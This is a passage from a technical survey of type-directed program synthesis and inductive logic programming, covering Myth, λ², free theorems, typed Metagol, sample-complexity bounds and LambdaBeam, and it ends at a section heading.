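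These three examples also fit a shorter program, which returns 0 for an empty list and otherwise returns the first element. The first elements of [1] and [2, 1] happen to equal the lengths of the lists. Frankle and colleagues found such unintended programs quite common. A user can rule this program out by adding the negative example that the length of [0] is not 0. A polymorphic type also rules it out, because the program cannot return an element of unknown type a as a number.

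### Examples as types

Frankle and colleagues show that an example is itself a kind of type. Let the type 0 contain only the number 0, and the type [] only the empty list. Then [] → 0 is the type of functions that return 0 for the empty list. With intersection types, written with ∧, the three examples for length combine into

[] → 0 ∧ [1] → 1 ∧ [2, 1] → 2.

Synthesis from examples thus becomes type inhabitation with refinement types. Users can also write specifications that lie between a single example and an ordinary type. The specification (0 ∨ 1) → 0 covers two inputs, and [Nat, Nat] → 2 requires the output 2 for every two-element list of natural numbers. Frankle and colleagues prove that their search rules are sound with respect to a largely standard type system. The rules are not complete, and the tool never generates the helper functions with extra arguments that some programs need.

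This reading suggests that a tool should use the examples everywhere, including when it chooses inputs for the functions it calls. Frankle and colleagues tested the idea on 51 small functions, mostly from Myth's benchmarks, with a limit of 100 seconds each. The last column gives the time for `take`, which returns the first n elements of a list.

| How the tool narrows the choice of inputs | Timeouts | Time for take |
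|---|---|---|
| By examples, exactly | 4 | 27.4 s |
| By examples for data, by simple types for other inputs | 0 | 27.5 s |
| By examples, with an approximation that admits some wrong inputs | 0 | 0.8 s |
| By simple types only, as in Myth | 0 | 0.3 s |

The method that used the least information, simple types alone, was the fastest. It synthesised 47 of the 51 functions in less than a second each, and the slowest, a tree traversal, took 14.5 seconds. Frankle and colleagues explain that the same simple types come up repeatedly, so the tool can reuse lists of candidates it has already generated. The examples define smaller sets of candidates, but these sets are irregular and rarely coincide, so more precise information about a program can slow the search for it.

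Osera and Zdancewic tested their tool, Myth, on more than 40 benchmarks and several larger programs. They report that it matched or beat earlier tools of its kind, either in running time or in the size of program it could synthesise. Most of the functions tested resemble exercises from an introductory programming course, and people who knew the tools chose the examples, so the results do not show how the tools would perform on examples from ordinary users.

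### λ²: from a recursion pattern to new examples

Many list functions follow one of a few recursion patterns, such as map, filter or a fold, which combines the elements one at a time into a single result. *Synthesizing Data Structure Transformations from Input-Output Examples* (Feser, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2015) presents λ², a tool built around this observation. λ² tries a pattern, leaves a hole for the function that the pattern needs, and derives examples for that function.

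Types narrow the guesses. If the examples are [] → 0, [1] → 1 and [1, 2] → 3, the output is an integer, so λ² does not try map or filter, which return lists. For the patterns that remain, it applies rules specific to each:

- Under map □, the example [1, 2] → [3, 4] yields 1 → 3 and 2 → 4 for the missing function. The example [1, 1] → [2, 3] refutes the guess, because no function sends 1 to two different results.
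- Under filter □, the example [1, 2, 3] → [2] yields 1 → false, 2 → true and 3 → false. The example [1, 2, 3] → [1, 3, 2] refutes the guess, because filter cannot change the order of elements.

A left fold reads a list from left to right and keeps a running result. If the examples give the result for [0, 1] and for [0, 1, 2], the missing function must turn the former result into the latter when it receives 2. Suppose the user wants to reverse a list and supplies [] → [], [0] → [0], [0, 1] → [1, 0] and [0, 1, 2] → [2, 1, 0]. The example for the empty list fixes the starting value as []. The others yield three examples for the missing function:

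| Running result | Next element | New result |
|---|---|---|
| [] | 0 | [0] |
| [0] | 1 | [1, 0] |
| [1, 0] | 2 | [2, 1, 0] |

A function that puts the new element at the front fits all three. The hypothesis already provides the recursion, and the remaining problem is small enough for λ² to solve by listing short expressions. λ² found the program in 0.01 seconds.

These deductions are sound, meaning that λ² never discards a pattern that could have worked, but they can lose information. If the user gives an example for [2, 3] but none for [2], λ² cannot deduce from it how the function treats 3. λ² therefore runs each finished program on the original examples before returning it.

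### Preferring the cheapest program

A program that compares its input with each example and returns the stored output fits any consistent set of examples, and types do not rule it out.

λ² avoids it by assigning each program a cost. Every operator and constant adds to the cost, so a lookup program becomes more expensive with each new example, while the cost of a fold stays the same. The search always extends the cheapest unfinished program. Holes cost nothing, so filling one can only raise the cost, and the first finished program that passes the examples is the cheapest one that exists. Feser and colleagues prove this as a theorem. It guarantees the lowest cost under a scale that they designed, in which a fold costs less than pattern matching, and the cheapest program may still be the wrong one.

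In one example from the λ² paper, a user wants everyone in a family tree who was born between 1800 and 1820. The birth years to keep in the examples are 1803, 1815, 1818 and 1812. All of these are divisible by three and none of the years to drop is, so a program that selects years divisible by three would also fit. λ² returns the intended program because the user supplied the date test as a component, and λ² assigns such components an especially low cost.

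λ² solved all 41 benchmark problems within ten minutes each, with a median time of 0.43 seconds. From four examples it found a program for the Cartesian product of a list of lists, and the program was exactly the one that David Barron and Christopher Strachey had published in 1966. When Feser and colleagues switched off the use of types in generating hypotheses, 27 of the 41 problems exceeded the time or memory limit. Reversing a list took 39 seconds instead of 0.01. Without the deduction rules, λ² was about six times slower on average. These comparisons are strong evidence that types make search cheaper. They do not test generalisation, because Feser and colleagues compared running times and not the behaviour of the programs on new inputs.

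In a separate experiment, Feser and colleagues generated examples at random and counted how many λ² needed to find the correct function in 90% of trials. The median was eight, compared with four when one of the researchers wrote the examples. Testing whether a list contains a given element took 88 random examples instead of eight, because a random list seldom contains a random element. On five problems, even 100 random examples were not enough. Feser and colleagues attribute these failures to the crude generator, but the same five problems were also the slowest with the researcher's examples, so the time limit may have contributed.

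### What one example fixes

A cost function only ranks the programs that fit the examples, but a polymorphic type can rule out all but one behaviour on inputs the examples don't cover.

A function of type ∀a. [a] → [a] has to work for elements of any type, so it cannot compare two elements, change one or create a new one. It can only select, repeat and reorder elements of the input list. Its choice of positions can depend on the list's length but not on its contents.

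Philip Wadler showed in 1989 how to turn such observations into equations, which he called free theorems because they follow from the type alone. The free theorem for f states that for every function g and every list xs,

f (map g xs) = map g (f xs).

Changing the elements first and then applying f gives the same result as applying f first. Now suppose a single example, f [1, 2, 3] = [3, 2, 1]. For any elements x, y and z of any type, let g send 1 to x, 2 to y and 3 to z. Then

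f [x, y, z] = f (map g [1, 2, 3]) = map g (f [1, 2, 3]) = map g [3, 2, 1] = [z, y, x].

So f reverses every list of length three, whether it contains numbers, words or other functions. This holds for every program of the type that fits the example, so it does not depend on the learner preferring simple programs.

The type [Int] → [Int] gives no such guarantee. Reversing the list, sorting it in descending order and subtracting every element from 4 all fit the example. On the input [5, 1, 7], they return [7, 1, 5], [7, 5, 1] and [−1, 3, −3] respectively.

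The elements of the example have to be distinct. If f [1, 1, 2] = [1], the output could have come from either of the first two positions. Even with distinct elements, one example determines the function's behaviour only on lists of that length, so no finite set of examples determines it for every length. For instance, a function that reverses lists of length three and returns the empty list for all others has the type ∀a. [a] → [a] and fits f [1, 2, 3] = [3, 2, 1]. A learner still needs something like λ²'s preference for simple programs to generalise from a few lengths to all of them.

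Some examples have no solution. No function of this type satisfies f [1, 2] = [1, 3], because 3 does not occur in the input.

Frankle and colleagues measured how much polymorphism reduces the size of specifications. They rewrote the specifications of 18 benchmark functions with polymorphic types and counted the nodes in each specification's syntax tree.

| Function | Original size | Polymorphic size | Share of original |
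|---|---|---|---|
| Add an element at the end of a list | 181 | 46 | 25% |
| map | 112 | 38 | 34% |
| take | 197 | 67 | 34% |
| Replace a value in a dictionary | 222 | 110 | 50% |
| append | 106 | 88 | 83% |

The other 13 specifications shrank to between 35% and 81% of their original size. For functions on dictionaries of numbers, the tool had tried to increment or decrement keys and values, and the researchers had to choose numbers carefully to prevent this. Making the keys and values abstract solved the problem. Synthesis times hardly changed, so the benefit was that the tool could find the intended program from a smaller specification. This supports the claim about generalisation, but indirectly, because Frankle and colleagues picked functions whose specifications looked easy to shorten.

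### Shapes and positions

A synthesiser could use this reasoning to reject partial programs that cannot lead to a solution, but free theorems are hard to automate because they hold for every function g. *Example-Based Reasoning about the Realizability of Polymorphic Programs* (Mulleners, Jeuring and Heeren, 2024) uses an equivalent description that a constraint solver can handle.

A container represents a list by separating its shape from its contents. The shape is the list's length n, the positions are 0 to n − 1, and the contents assign an element to each position. A polymorphic function between containers consists of two simpler functions. One maps the input shape to the output shape, and the other maps each output position to the input position that supplies its element.

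| Function | Output length for input length n | Source of output position i |
|---|---|---|
| reverse | n | n − 1 − i |
| tail (drop the first element) | n − 1 | i + 1 |

When the input and output both have length three, there are 3³ = 27 possible ways to fill the output positions. The example f [1, 2, 3] = [3, 2, 1] selects one of them. The output length is an ordinary numerical function of the input length, and parametricity does not restrict that function, so other lengths remain open.

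An example now becomes a finite list of constraints. The shape function must send the input length to the output length, and each output position must have a source that holds the same element. For f [1, 2] = [1, 3], output position 0 can use input position 0, but output position 1 has no source that holds 3, so the solver reports a contradiction. Examples can also contradict one another. Suppose a user wants a function of type ∀a. [a] → [a] that sorts a list and removes duplicates. The examples f [A, A] = [A] and f [A, B] = [A, B] require two different output lengths for input length 2. The examples f [A, B] = [A, B] and f [B, A] = [A, B] agree on length but require two different sources for output position 0.

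The method becomes more useful with unfinished programs. Suppose a synthesiser tries to write reverse as map □. The example [1, 2, 3] → [3, 2, 1] yields 1 → 3, 2 → 2 and 3 → 1 for the missing function. These don't conflict under λ²'s rules for map, since some function on integers satisfies all three. But the missing function has type a → a for an unknown a, so it can only be the identity. The identity cannot send 1 to 3, so the synthesiser can drop map.

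Folds take more work because the intermediate results are unknown. A right fold processes a list from the end. Mulleners and colleagues show that tail is not a right fold using only two examples, tail [A, B, C] = [B, C] and tail [D, E] = [E]. To compute the result for [A, B, C], the fold computes its result for [B, C] and then combines that with A. A polymorphic function must treat [B, C] the same way as [D, E], so the result for [B, C] must be [C]. The last step therefore has only A and C available and cannot produce the B that the example requires.

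This reasoning also relaxes trace completeness. The examples no longer have to cover each list that a recursive call receives, only each length. The set tail [A, B, C] = [B, C], tail [1, 2] = [2] and tail [true] = [] is enough, even though its lists have elements of different types. Given such a set, and containers with finitely many positions for each shape, it is decidable whether a suitable fold exists.

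To evaluate the method, Mulleners and colleagues took 16 polymorphic functions from Haskell's standard library and tested whether each one is a fold. With four to ten hand-picked examples per function, the tool correctly classified 12 as folds and 4 (tail, init, drop and index) as not. Each answer took between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds. When the researchers removed every other example, the solver gave no answer for unzip, which separates a list of pairs into two lists, but the times for the other functions stayed similar. For some types that involve pairs, the standard translation made the solver time out, so the researchers had to write more efficient translations by hand.

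They consider these times short enough to give a programmer feedback, but too long for a check at every step of a search. A synthesiser could instead run the check once at the start to choose a recursion pattern. They did not build the method into a synthesiser, so the evaluation does not show how much search it would save or how many more programs would be synthesised correctly.

### Learning in System F

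Myth and λ² work best when a program returns data such as numbers and lists. If an example's output is itself a function, the tool must check whether two functions are equal, which no algorithm can do in a language that can express every computable function.

The difficulty arises even for numbers if the language represents them as functions. In the Church encoding, the number n is the function that applies another function n times, so to check the example f(1) = 2, a tool has to compare two functions. To handle this comparison, Velez-Ginorio and Amin give up Turing-completeness, the ability to express every computable function, and learn programs in System F, where every program halts. Their tool evaluates both functions to normal form and checks whether the results are identical except for variable names.

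Two ways of adding Church numbers, one that starts from the first number and one that starts from the second, agree on every pair of numbers but have different normal forms. If an example's output were one of these functions, the tool's test would therefore reject a candidate that returned the other.

Velez-Ginorio and Amin state two completeness results. With types alone, their rules can derive a normal-form program from a type exactly when the program has that type. With types and examples, they can derive every program that has the type and satisfies the examples. The matching soundness result guarantees that a learned program has the requested type. Velez-Ginorio and Amin omit the proofs for the version with examples and refer to similar ones in Osera's dissertation.

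As with Canonical-min, completeness does not guarantee that a search ends, since inhabitation in System F is undecidable. The implementation gives up some completeness for speed. When it uses a polymorphic function, it instantiates it only with types that already occur in the context, so it misses programs that need other types.

System F can still express a great deal. Data types such as lists and trees are encoded as functions that fold over their contents. Using a multiplication function supplied by the researchers, the tool took 54 seconds to learn an evaluator for arithmetic expressions from ten examples. Of the 17 benchmark programs, 11 took less than a second each. Users can also arrange problems in sequence, since each function the tool learns becomes a component for the next. For example, a function that tests whether two numbers are both zero is much easier to learn after the logical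 operation "and". However, a larger context also means more candidates to search, and Velez-Ginorio and Amin report that performance suffers on complex programs, partly because the encodings make every program longer.

### Language features that weaken parametricity

The argument from one example to all lists of length three assumes that a polymorphic function cannot examine the list's elements. This holds in System F and in the restricted language of Frankle and colleagues, but not in many practical languages.

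Type inspection weakens the guarantee most. If a program can check at run time whether an element is an integer, f can reverse lists of integers and leave all other lists unchanged. It then fits f [1, 2, 3] = [3, 2, 1] but returns ["a", "b", "c"] unchanged. After a successful check, f can also do arithmetic on the elements, so the example no longer guarantees that f reverses even other integer lists of length three. Haskell offers a more disciplined form of inspection. A function of type ∀a. Ord a ⇒ [a] → [a] may compare elements, so sorting in descending order also fits the example. The constraint Ord a is part of the type, so a reader can at least see that the stronger conclusion does not apply. Mulleners and colleagues leave such constraints out of their method.

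Side effects can make a function behave differently from one call to the next. A function with access to a counter could reverse its input on the first call and return it unchanged on the second. The example would then describe only one call, and the equation f (map g xs) = map g (f xs) could fail because its two sides run f at different times. The function could also write to a file while returning the correct list, and neither the type nor the example would show this. Languages that record effects in types avoid the problem because a function that uses a counter or a file has a different type from ∀a. [a] → [a].

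Non-termination is less harmful. The type ∀a. a → a contains looping programs as well as the identity, and f may loop on lists of length four. For lists of length three, the example still fixes the result as long as the elements are ordinary values, since f finished on [1, 2, 3] and its behaviour cannot depend on which ordinary values the list contains. In a lazy language such as Haskell, an element may itself be a computation that never ends. If f can force the evaluation of an element, it may never finish where plain reversal would return a list. Mulleners and colleagues avoid these cases by considering only functions that return a result for every input. They changed the types of some library functions to meet this requirement. For example, Haskell's head fails on an empty list, but their version returns an optional value.

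## Typed learning of logic programs: what types rule out

Inductive logic programming (ILP) produces logical rules instead of functions. The learner receives positive examples, which its program must prove, and negative examples, which it must not prove. It also receives background knowledge, which consists of facts and rules it can build on. Most ILP systems write programs in Prolog or a similar language, and Prolog has no types for its predicates. Researchers can therefore add type checks to a working learner and compare it with the original. Such a comparison is harder with a tool such as Myth, which uses typing rules to direct its search.

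### Filling in rule templates

A predicate is a named relation, such as parent, that is true or false for given arguments. Suppose the background knowledge contains the facts parent(alice, bob) and parent(bob, charlie), and the learner receives the example grandparent(alice, charlie).

Meta-interpretive learning is a form of ILP that restricts rules to a few templates, called metarules. The chain metarule is

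P(A, B) ← Q(A, C), R(C, B)

where the arrow means "if" and the comma means "and". The letters A, B and C stand for individuals, while P, Q and R are slots for predicates. The learner fills the slots by trying to prove the example:

1. It matches P(A, B) with the example, so P is grandparent, A is alice and B is charlie.
2. It tries parent for Q and finds that C can be bob.
3. It tries parent for R. Since parent(bob, charlie) is a known fact, the proof is complete.

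The learner then returns the rule grandparent(A, B) ← parent(A, C), parent(C, B), which works for any family. If no known predicate fits a slot, the learner can invent a new one and use another metarule to define it. It tries programs with one rule first, then two, and so on, so the first program it finds has as few rules as possible.

A metarule with j predicates to the right of the arrow has j + 1 slots, and each slot can hold any of p predicates. With T metarules, there are therefore at most (T pʲ⁺¹)ⁿ programs of n rules. For metarules like chain, j is 2, so the limit is (T p³)ⁿ.

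### Shorter programs through higher-order definitions

Because n is an exponent, a shorter program makes the space much smaller. Cropper, Morel and Muggleton (2019), in *Learning higher-order logic programs*, shorten programs by adding higher-order definitions such as map to the background knowledge. In one of their examples, the learner has to decrypt messages in which each letter has moved one place along the alphabet, so that "joevdujwf" becomes "inductive". A first-order program, which cannot pass predicates as arguments, needs seven rules of the permitted shape. Most of them take lists apart and put them back together. With map, three rules are enough:

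- `decrypt(A,B) ← map(A,B,decrypt1)`
- `decrypt1(A,B) ← char_to_int(A,C), decrypt2(C,B)`
- `decrypt2(A,B) ← prec(A,C), int_to_char(C,B)`

The second and third rules turn a letter into a number, subtract one and turn the result back into a letter.

The learner has to invent decrypt1 while using map. Metagol, an existing Prolog system for meta-interpretive learning, could not do this because it passed any call to map to Prolog, which requires the predicate to be defined in advance. Cropper and colleagues' extension, Metagol_ho, works through the definition of map instead. To prove that some unknown R maps [1, 2, 3] to [c, d, e], it breaks the goal into R(1, c), R(2, d) and R(3, e). These smaller goals serve as examples for the new predicate, much as λ² derives examples for the function missing from a map.

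Higher-order definitions also have a cost. A rule that uses map has an extra slot for the predicate it passes, and with k extra slots the limit becomes (T pʲ⁺¹⁺ᵏ)ⁿ. For the decryption task, the shorter program more than makes up for this:

| | First-order | With map |
|---|---|---|
| Metarules, T | 4 | 5 |
| Predicates, p | 6 | 7 |
| Extra slots, k | 0 | 1 |
| Rules, n | 7 | 3 |
| Largest number of programs | (4 × 6³)⁷ ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁰ | (5 × 7⁴)³ ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² |

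(The paper gives the last figure as about 10¹³, but its own values produce the smaller number.)

Cropper and colleagues prove that higher-order definitions lower their bound on the number of examples needed when n₁ − n₂ > k n₂ / (j + 1), where n₁ is the number of rules the first-order program needs and n₂ the number the higher-order program needs. With chain-like metarules (j = 2) and one extra slot (k = 1), the first-order program must be more than a third longer than the higher-order one. A task with no repetition to abstract away may not meet this condition, in which case the definitions only add choices.

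The method also requires the user to supply map and the other definitions, and each use of a definition needs its own rule. Cropper and colleagues give the example of reversing a list, adding one to each element and doubling the result, which takes five rules in their system although a single rule with three calls could express it.

### Accuracy under a ten-minute limit

Cropper and colleagues compared Metagol and Metagol_ho on four tasks, using one to ten positive examples and an equal number of negative ones. They tested each learned program on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples. If a system found no program within ten minutes, they counted every test example as false, which gives an accuracy of 50%.

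| Task | Metagol_ho | Metagol |
|---|---|---|
| Pour tea or coffee for each guest | Almost always found the target program | Often ran out of time |
| Advance all pawns to the last rank | Close to 100% accuracy from about six examples | About 50% accuracy, rarely found a program |
| Drop the last letter of every word | 100% accuracy from two examples | Found no program |
| Decrypt a message | More accurate and faster | Less accurate and slower |

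On the chess and word tasks, Metagol_ho typically took less than two seconds. The accuracy gap between it and Metagol is large, but much of it comes from how unfinished searches were scored. On the chess task, for instance, Metagol scored about 50% because it seldom returned any program, so the score is little evidence of how well its programs would have generalised.

The effect of the time limit is easier to see in a second pair of systems, HEXMIL and its higher-order extension. Both translate the learning problem into constraints for a solver, and the translation grows with the number of constants in the examples. On the word task, the higher-order version became less accurate as it received more examples, because its learning times rose sharply. Given enough time, a learner should not become less accurate when it receives more correct examples.

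### Type checks on predicates

Older ILP systems mostly use types in mode declarations, which also mark arguments as inputs or outputs. *Refinement Type Directed Search for Meta-Interpretive Learning of Higher-Order Logic Programs* (Morel, 2021), an Oxford master's thesis from 2017–18, added polymorphic types to the higher-order version of Metagol. *Typed Meta-interpretive Learning of Logic Programs* (Morel, Cropper and Ong, 2019) presents a later version of the work.

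The user specifies the argument types of each background predicate. For example, succ, which relates a number to the next one, has type [int, int], and tail has type [list(X), list(X)] for any X. The metarules also have types. In the chain metarule, the second argument of Q must have the same type as the first argument of R, because both are C.

Morel works through a case in which the learner must prove P([true, false, true], [1]) and considers this invented rule:

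inv(A, B) ← tail(A, C), map(C, B, succ)

The untyped learner runs the rule. It computes the tail [false, true], applies the definition of map, and reaches the goal succ(false, 1). It rejects the rule only when this goal fails. The typed learner compares the type of the goal, [list(bool), list(int)], with the type of the rule, [list(int), list(int)]. Since bool and int differ, it rejects the rule before running it.

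The check uses unification, the equation-solving procedure that Prolog uses to match goals with rules. Morel's system keeps two types for each invented predicate, one for the values in the current proof and one that is as general as possible. If the system invents a predicate that returns the second element of a list and first uses it on integers, it can later reuse the predicate on a list of lists.

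### The cubic reduction

Suppose that only a fraction r of the predicates have types that could occur in a solution. Replacing p by rp in the formula for chain-like metarules gives

(T (rp)³)ⁿ = r³ⁿ (T p³)ⁿ

so types shrink the space by a factor of r³ⁿ. For a single rule, the reduction is the cube of r, because the rule has three slots. This is the "cubic" reduction that Morel reports in terms of the number of typed background predicates. With more rules, the exponent is larger.

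In the grandparent example, eight irrelevant predicates such as head and length bring the total to ten, so there are 10³ = 1,000 ways to fill the chain metarule. Only parent and grandparent have the right type, which leaves 2³ = 8. For a program of three rules, one metarule and 20 predicates, the untyped space has up to 20⁹ ≈ 5.1 × 10¹¹ programs. If half the predicates are relevant, the typed space has up to 10⁹, 512 times fewer.

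Morel and colleagues tested this last case with 20 copies of succ, giving some of them a dummy type. No program could solve the task, so each system had to search its whole space. They report that, with half the predicates relevant, types reduced Metagol's learning time by "approximately 500%", which presumably means it ran about five times faster, a useful gain but far less than 512-fold. When every predicate was relevant, the typed version was slightly slower because it still had to handle the types.

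Morel's thesis partly explains the gap. In a similar experiment with programs of up to three rules, the typed learner always took 83 proof steps, however many irrelevant predicates Morel added. The untyped learner's work grew roughly with the fourth power of the number of predicates, whereas the formula predicts the ninth. One reason is that the predicate on the left of a rule must be either the one in the examples or an invented one, so the learner cannot choose it freely. Morel notes that this accounts for only part of the difference. The formula gives an upper limit on the number of programs, many of which the learner never considers.

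These tests also favour types, because the irrelevant predicates accept the same values as the relevant ones and differ only in their labels. In a more realistic test, Morel used the task of learning a program that drops the last element of each inner list, and added random predicates of several types. The typed learner was still faster, but by less, because the untyped learner could discard many predicates without types when their values did not match those in the proof.

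### Refinement types in logic programs

A polymorphic type cannot reject the same invented rule if the goal is P([1, 0, 1], [1]), since both arguments are now lists of integers. The rule still cannot work, because tail removes one element and map keeps the length the same. Morel expresses this with refinement types on the background predicates:

- tail(A, C) requires length(A) = length(C) + 1
- map(C, B, F) requires length(C) = length(B)

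Together these conditions imply length(A) = length(B) + 1. For the goal above, this becomes 3 = 2, so the learner can reject the rule without running it. The user does not have to write a condition for the invented rule, because the system combines the conditions of the predicates in it.

Morel's system extends this to the whole unfinished program. Each time the learner uses a background or invented predicate, the system passes all the conditions collected so far to an SMT solver, a tool that checks whether logical formulas can be true together. If the conditions contradict each other, no further step can repair the program, so the learner backtracks.

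The refinement-typed learner needed fewer proof steps than the version with polymorphic types alone, but it was much slower overall. Prolog's running time was trivial compared with the time spent waiting for the solver, even though Morel limited the solver to 30 milliseconds per check. Conditions on lists need recursive functions such as length, and the logic that supports them is undecidable. The system also calls the solver very often and starts from scratch each time, although most checks only add a few conditions to the previous one.

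The evidence for the saving in proof steps is also limited. Morel ran ten trials per setting, with high variance, and in the second of two experiments the two typed learners explored spaces of similar size. Morel describes the work as a proof of concept and suggests letting the solver reuse its earlier results.

### How many examples a smaller space needs

Cropper et al. and Morel et al. argue that a smaller hypothesis space also improves accuracy. They rely on a 1987 result by Anselm Blumer and others, which follows from a short calculation.

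Assume that the training examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the program will run. Call a program bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of those inputs. A bad program fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). If the hypothesis space H contains |H| programs, the probability that at least one bad program fits every example is at most |H| e^(−εm). To keep this probability below δ, it is enough to have

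m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

For example, let ε and δ both be 0.05. If the learner has 1,000 predicates and needs one rule of the chain form, the space contains 1,000³ = 10⁹ programs, and the bound is about 475 examples. If types leave only 100 predicates, the space contains 10⁶ programs and the bound falls to about 337. An exhaustive search becomes a thousand times shorter, but the number of examples falls by less than a third because the bound depends on the logarithm of |H|.

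The bound covers the worst case and can be far higher than the number of examples a learner needs. For the decryption task, the same values of ε and δ give a bound of about 1,007 examples for the first-order space and 624 for the higher-order one. On the word task, whose higher-order program has a similar structure, Metagol_ho reached full accuracy with two examples. The bound also assumes that H contains a correct program. If types exclude every correct program, the learner may find no program that fits the examples, however many it receives.

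### When types change the returned program

The calculation assumes that any bad program might fit the examples by luck. However, most ill-typed programs may fail on the examples anyway, as in the count of 25 programs. Removing those that do lowers |H| and therefore the bound, but does not change the learner's accuracy. The smaller bound also applies to the untyped learner, since programs that can never fit the examples need not be counted.

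Morel proves that the typed and untyped learners return the same program if both have unlimited time. They search in the same order, and the typed learner skips only branches that contain no solution, so both find the same solution first. Morel therefore measured proof steps and time but not accuracy.

Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2025), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, apply the same principle without types. Their system, Shrinker, uses the background knowledge to remove pointless rules before learning starts. For example, it can detect that no number is both even and odd, then exclude every rule that requires a number to be both. A type check would miss this, since both predicates apply to integers. In one case, ten seconds of preprocessing reduced the learning time from more than ten hours to two seconds. Accuracy stayed the same, as expected from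 their proof that Shrinker never removes an optimal program.

Types can still improve generalisation by helping the learner find a better program within a time limit. Higher-order definitions can have a similar effect, but they also change which programs are shortest, so a learner that prefers short programs may return a different one once map is available, even with unlimited time. The experiments on higher-order programs cannot separate this effect from that of the time limit, because the first-order learner so often failed to finish.

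Types also help when they exclude a program that fits the examples but is wrong elsewhere. *Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) gives an example of a type error in a rule about bank clients, where applied(C, L) means that client C applied for loan L:

- Well-typed: credit_score(C) ← applied(C, L), approved(L)
- Ill-typed: credit_score(C) ← applied(L, C), approved(L)

If the clients have names and the loans have codes, the ill-typed rule never holds, so the learner would discard it even without types. But if the bank numbers both its clients and its loans from 1, the fact applied(7, 12) means that client 7 applied for loan 12, and the ill-typed rule uses it to conclude that client 12 has a credit score if loan 7 was approved. With only a few examples, such conclusions could all happen to be correct, but a type declaration would still exclude the rule.

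Morel's proof assumes that a predicate never succeeds on values outside its declared type. When that assumption fails, the proof does not apply. The typed and untyped learners can then return different programs, and the typed learner's program is not always better. For example, if a user declares that a predicate works only on lists of integers when it works on any list, the type check may reject the correct program for a list of words.

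## Typed search guided by neural networks and by evolution

The learners described so far try programs in an order their designers fixed in advance, usually shortest or simplest first. A neural network can instead learn from earlier tasks which programs to try next. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of imperfect programs and makes new ones from the best. LambdaBeam and Typed Neuro-Symbolic Program Synthesis use neural networks, HOTGP (Higher-Order Typed Genetic Programming) uses evolution, and all three work with functions as values.

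It is hard to tell how much types contribute to such systems. A typed synthesiser usually also has pure functions (which compute a result and do nothing else), higher-order functions in place of loops, and a library that suits both. Any of these could explain a better score. To isolate the effect of types, an experiment has to switch off only the types, as Feser and colleagues did with λ².

### Why lambdas are hard for a bottom-up search

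A bottom-up search starts with the inputs and a few constants, applies operations to them, and stores each result to use in larger programs. If the input xs is [3, 1, 2] and the required output is [1, 4, 9], the search might compute sort xs = [1, 2, 3]. A neural network can learn to recognise this value as a useful step by comparing it with the required output.

This works less well for a lambda, a function without a name such as λu. u + 1. A lambda has no value to compare until it receives an input, and that input is not yet known during the search. For example, the higher-order function zipwith uses λu₁, u₂. u₁ + u₂ to add two lists element by element, while scanl1 uses it to compute running totals.

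DeepCoder, a neural synthesiser that Matej Balog and colleagues published in 2017, chooses lambdas from a small fixed set, such as λx. x − 1 and λx, y. max(x, y). It cannot write new ones, such as the absolute value function, λx. max(x, 0 − x). *LAMBDABEAM* (Shi, Dai and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fixed set with 23 ordinary operations, five higher-order functions and six integer constants, from which it builds its own lambdas.

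### Building lambdas from complete pieces

Suppose the search needs the expression λv. map (λu. v + u²) (sort xs). The inner function λu. v + u² uses v, which has no meaning outside the larger expression, so the search could not run this function on its own. LambdaBeam never builds such a fragment. It builds a function that takes both variables as inputs and connects them later:

| Step | Operation | Result |
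|---|---|---|
| 1 | square | λv₁. v₁² |
| 2 | add | λv₁, v₂. v₁ + v₂² |
| 3 | sort | sort xs |
| 4 | map | λv₁. map (λu. v₁ + u²) (sort xs) |

Each step uses an operator called merge, which takes an operation, the pieces to combine, and a variable name for each input of those pieces. The names determine which inputs the pieces share. When merge multiplies λv. v + 1 by λv. v − 1, using the same name for both inputs gives (v₁ + 1) × (v₁ − 1), and using different names gives (v₁ + 1) × (v₂ − 1).

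Merge also standardises variable names, so λx. x + 1 and λy. y + 1 count as one function. Like Myth, it writes out a definition for every function that it passes to another function. Shi and colleagues prove that merge can still build a solution to any task that is solvable in the language.

### How the network chooses pieces

LambdaBeam describes a lambda to its network by what the lambda does. It runs the lambda on 16 fixed sets of inputs and checks each result for properties such as being even, positive or sorted. It also compares each result with the inputs and the task's required output. The network receives the share of runs in which each property holds, so lambdas that behave alike get similar descriptions even if their code differs.

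The search goes through the operations in turn. For each one, the network selects pieces one at a time from everything found so far, then selects the variable names for merge. Shi and colleagues trained the network on about 6.5 million randomly generated tasks with known solutions, rewarding choices that led towards the known program. On a new task, LambdaBeam restarts the search from scratch every few seconds, because a search that makes poor choices early may not find a solution.

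Types play a small part in this process. The language has only integers, truth values and lists of integers. Merge ensures that every function receives the right number of inputs, so map always gets a function of one input. However, six of the 23 ordinary operations take two integers and return an integer, as zipwith requires, so types cannot be used to choose between addition and maximum, for example. Shi and colleagues say that the types in their domain are not informative enough to narrow the search sufficiently.

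### LambdaBeam's results

Shi and colleagues tested LambdaBeam on 100 handwritten and 100 randomly generated tasks, with ten minutes per task. It solved an average of 67.2 of the handwritten tasks, 24% more than λ², the next best system. One task was to replace every occurrence of a number f in a list xs with another number r. LambdaBeam found map (λu. if u = f then r else u) xs in all five trials, with a median time of 202 seconds.

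The other competitors were an exhaustive search, a neural network that wrote programs directly from the examples, and PaLM, a 62-billion-parameter language model that wrote Python. LambdaBeam also came first on the generated tasks, though by a smaller margin. PaLM is far weaker than current language models, so its score is little evidence of how the two approaches would compare today.

The researchers checked generalisation by running each solution on two further inputs. LambdaBeam still solved the most handwritten tasks correctly, by a margin of almost eight. Exhaustive search did slightly better on the generated tasks, partly because it always returns a shortest program and the researchers had defined the correct program as a shortest one. The test is also weak, since a wrong program can easily pass on both inputs.

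Many of PaLM's programs failed this test because they compared the input with each example and returned the stored output. On the larger generated tasks, every program it found did this. LambdaBeam could not produce such programs because its small language has no practical way to express them. This protection came from the restricted language rather than from types, since a lookup program in Python can be well typed.

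Exhaustive search used the same language and operations as LambdaBeam, so comparing the two isolates the effect of neural guidance. The experiments did not include a version of LambdaBeam without types, so they do not measure how much types contributed.

### Types as information for a network

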